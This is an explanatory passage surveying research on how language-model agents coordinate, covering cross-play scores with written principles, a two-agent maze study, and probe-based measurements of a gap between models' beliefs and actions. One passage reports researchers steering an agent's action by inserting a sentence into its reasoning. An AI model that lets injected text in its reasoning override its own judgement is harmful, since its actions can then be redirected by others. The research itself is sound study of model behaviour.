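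Agents this cautious miss out on plans like one that Gemini 3 Pro wrote for the scrambled version. In that plan, Alice always presses the same button for the same answer. Bob declines to guess in the first round, learns the correct answer afterwards, and from then on knows what each signal means. The pair earns 0.5 + 9 × 10 = 90.5. The code is arbitrary at first, but both players have good reason to keep using it once Bob has seen it in use. The hand-written principles don't distinguish a convention that an agent assumes from one that a pair has just established. The researchers note that Off-Belief Learning would have the same weakness, because it interprets a partner's past moves as if they were random.

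On the brittle bridge, caution prevented collapses but more often left the agents waiting for each other to go first. The bridge collapses if both agents stay on it for too long, which costs the team 1,000 points. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −150 points without the principles and −16 with them. Even one collapse in 50 games would have lowered the average by about 20, so the bridge can't have collapsed in the games with the principles.

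The principles were less useful to code agents. They clearly helped only in the red-arrow game and the cat-and-dog game.

| Who wrote the two players | Without principles | With principles |
|---|---|---|
| **One program for both** | 9.75 | 5.50 |
| **Two programs from the same model** | 2.41 | 4.55 |
| **Programs from different models** | −0.51 | 4.46 |

Without the principles, a developer who tested each program only with itself would have seen near-perfect scores. Testing several programs from one model could also mislead the developer, because GPT-5.2's programs averaged 9.54 with each other but −3.03 with programs from other models.

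The researchers also used an automated search to find better wording. GPT-5.4 proposed changes to the text, and the search kept those that improved cross-play in the cat-and-dog and bridge tasks. The resulting sentence is about a third as long as the hand-written text and tells agents to prefer actions that would "still be reasonable under several plausible partner interpretations". Grok 4.1 Fast, as a text agent, had higher average scores with this sentence than with the hand-written text, but neither text improved the Hanabi scores.

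The strongest evidence that written principles help models from different companies coordinate comes from a later round of the cat-and-dog game. Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 played five games in each of the 16 possible pairings of Alice and Bob. The average score was 3.3 without help and 4.3 with examples of good coordination from other games. With the hand-written principles, every pair scored 5 in every game. Even without help, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored exactly 5 as Alice with every partner, the score for always removing the wall, whereas its predecessor had risked using the light.

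### Solving a maze together

The agents in these games could hardly communicate. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models that could write to each other freely. Two agents each received a text map of the same six-by-six maze with about half the cells hidden, but together the maps showed every cell. The agents had to agree on every move and had up to 50 turns to find a route. They were not told how to describe positions or directions.

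Another model, GPT-4.1, extracted the agreed route from the conversation. A program then checked the route under many possible coordinate systems, so unusual notation wouldn't count as an error. A pair scored 1 for reaching the goal and a fraction for getting part of the way.

Each model also solved mazes alone, first with the full map and then with both half-maps, which tested whether it could combine them. About a third of the models did significantly worse with the half-maps than with the full map. Nearly all did worse when working with a copy of themselves than when working alone. The drop was especially large for small distilled models, which are trained to imitate larger ones.

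As in the CooperBench coding tasks, different training can't explain why a model performs worse with a copy of itself than alone. The drop is the combined loss from exchanging information, misunderstanding it and settling on a plan.

Some of the failures occurred because the agents took different literal meanings from the same message. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, the first agent gave positions as row and column, and the second read them as column and row. Neither noticed the mismatch, because the start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order.

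A mixed pair usually scored no higher than its stronger model did with a copy of itself. It could score lower than its weaker model did with a copy, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini did when paired with each other. Scores also depended on which model spoke first. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 began and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did.

The opening messages suggest why. When paired with a copy of itself, o3 began by defining a coordinate system, fixing the starting point and asking for the missing cells, while GPT-4.1 mini only explained what the map symbols meant. The second speaker tended to imitate the first. When GPT-4.1 mini began, o3 still proposed coordinates but no longer tried to establish the whole map.

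Davidson and colleagues used this to help weaker models. They had o3 write the opening message, then replaced o3 with another copy of the weaker model. That message substantially raised the pair's score, although o3 had seen only half the maze and couldn't have given away the route. Bringing in o3 later helped less the longer the weaker models had already talked. The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are out of date, but agreeing on terms before making plans probably helps other models too.

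Pairs of agents using the same model had 0.6 times the odds of mixed pairs of having any disagreement. When they did disagree, they were just as likely as mixed pairs of similar strength to dispute terms or strategy rather than facts about the maze.

### When a model doesn't act on its own belief

A model can also read the situation correctly but choose an action that doesn't follow from its belief, which researchers call the belief–action gap. Suppose a robot believes that its partner will lift with probability 0.8, so that always lifting would earn 8 on average and never lifting would earn 2. If the robot lifts only 60% of the time, it earns 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6, little better than the 5 it would earn by tossing a coin.

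To measure the gap, researchers need to know what a model believes. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, asked the models directly and also used linear probes. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts a hidden fact, such as an opponent's strategy, from the network's internal activity just before it chooses an action. The researchers fitted each probe to games where they knew the answer and tested it on new games.

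They studied three openly available models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, in three kinds of game:

- In repeated two-action games, the model faced an opponent who chose between A and B with fixed probabilities.
- In an extended form of Kuhn poker, three players each held one hidden card from a deck of 20.
- In *The Chameleon*, players who knew a secret word tried to identify the one player who didn't.

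The probes recovered hidden facts more accurately than the models' own answers did in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word in *The Chameleon*, where the researchers had to use a cruder probe.

In the two-action games, the researchers calculated what each model would have earned by choosing the best response to its decoded belief. This would have raised the expected payoff in about 95% of games, but some of those gains were tiny, so the size of the shortfall is more informative. Llama achieved 34.4% of the possible improvement over random choice, and acting on its decoded belief would have captured 96.2% of the remaining improvement.

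The probe may have been reading a stored tally of past moves rather than a belief, since a similar formula that saw only the visible history estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well. But the researchers found the same shortfall when they used the models' stated beliefs, which required no probe.

Part of the cause was a bias toward the letter A. The models often gave A a probability above 0.9 when it was the best response to the decoded belief, but gave B a much lower probability when B was best. Swapping the labels showed that the models favoured the letter, not the option listed first. Stating the decoded belief in the prompt reduced the bias but didn't reliably raise payoffs. The prompts also told the models to answer with a single letter, which may have made the bias worse. In a newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, the gap largely closed with two actions but returned with three.

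In October 2026, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, examined what reasoning changes. One agent, running on gpt-oss 20B, moved through a grid where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers decoded its beliefs about the state *s* (its position, the key and the door) and estimated from its choices how much it valued the outcome of each action, *g*(*s*, *a*). They defined the gap for the chosen action *a* as

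gap = maxₐ′ E[g(s, a′)] − E[g(s, a)],

where the averages are over the decoded belief. The gap is zero if no other action looks better under that belief.

Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the agent had to act immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Its decoded beliefs about the grid became less precise as it reasoned, so better beliefs can't explain the improvement. Both averages are rough, because the estimated values predicted only 29% of the agent's actions in unfamiliar states before reasoning and 45% after. Guessing among the four actions would be right 25% of the time.

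More direct evidence came from questioning the agent about its surroundings. In three examples, it correctly reported a wall in one direction and then walked into it. The agent's preferred action often changed during reasoning, and in 161 cases it changed from a good move to a bad one. In 66 of those cases, all six of the agent's reports about its current state were right throughout.

Okcu and colleagues could also change the agent's action by inserting a sentence into its reasoning that said its second choice was correct. The agent always switched if it had given its eventual action a probability below 0.7, and it switched 62.5% of the time if that probability was above 0.95. A message from a teammate might have a similar influence, but the agent may give more weight to its own reasoning.

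None of these experiments measured a team with a shared reward. The opponents in the two-action games never adapted, poker players compete, *The Chameleon* sets a group against one player, and the grid had a single agent. But the results show that two agents could receive the same message, interpret it the same way and form the same belief, yet still fail because one of them doesn't act on that belief. Agreeing on a convention wouldn't be enough to fix this, since the agent might not follow the convention either.

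The 95% figure doesn't apply to teams, because an error that lowers one agent's payoff against a fixed opponent may help it coordinate with a partner that makes the same error. Suppose both robots choose action A with probability 0.9, whatever they believe. If A means "lift", they match 82% of the time and average 8.2. If A means "switch lanes" in the corridor, they average 1.8. Robots that used their beliefs perfectly could also fail, since two that switch to their best responses at the same moment can swap actions and still fail to coordinate.
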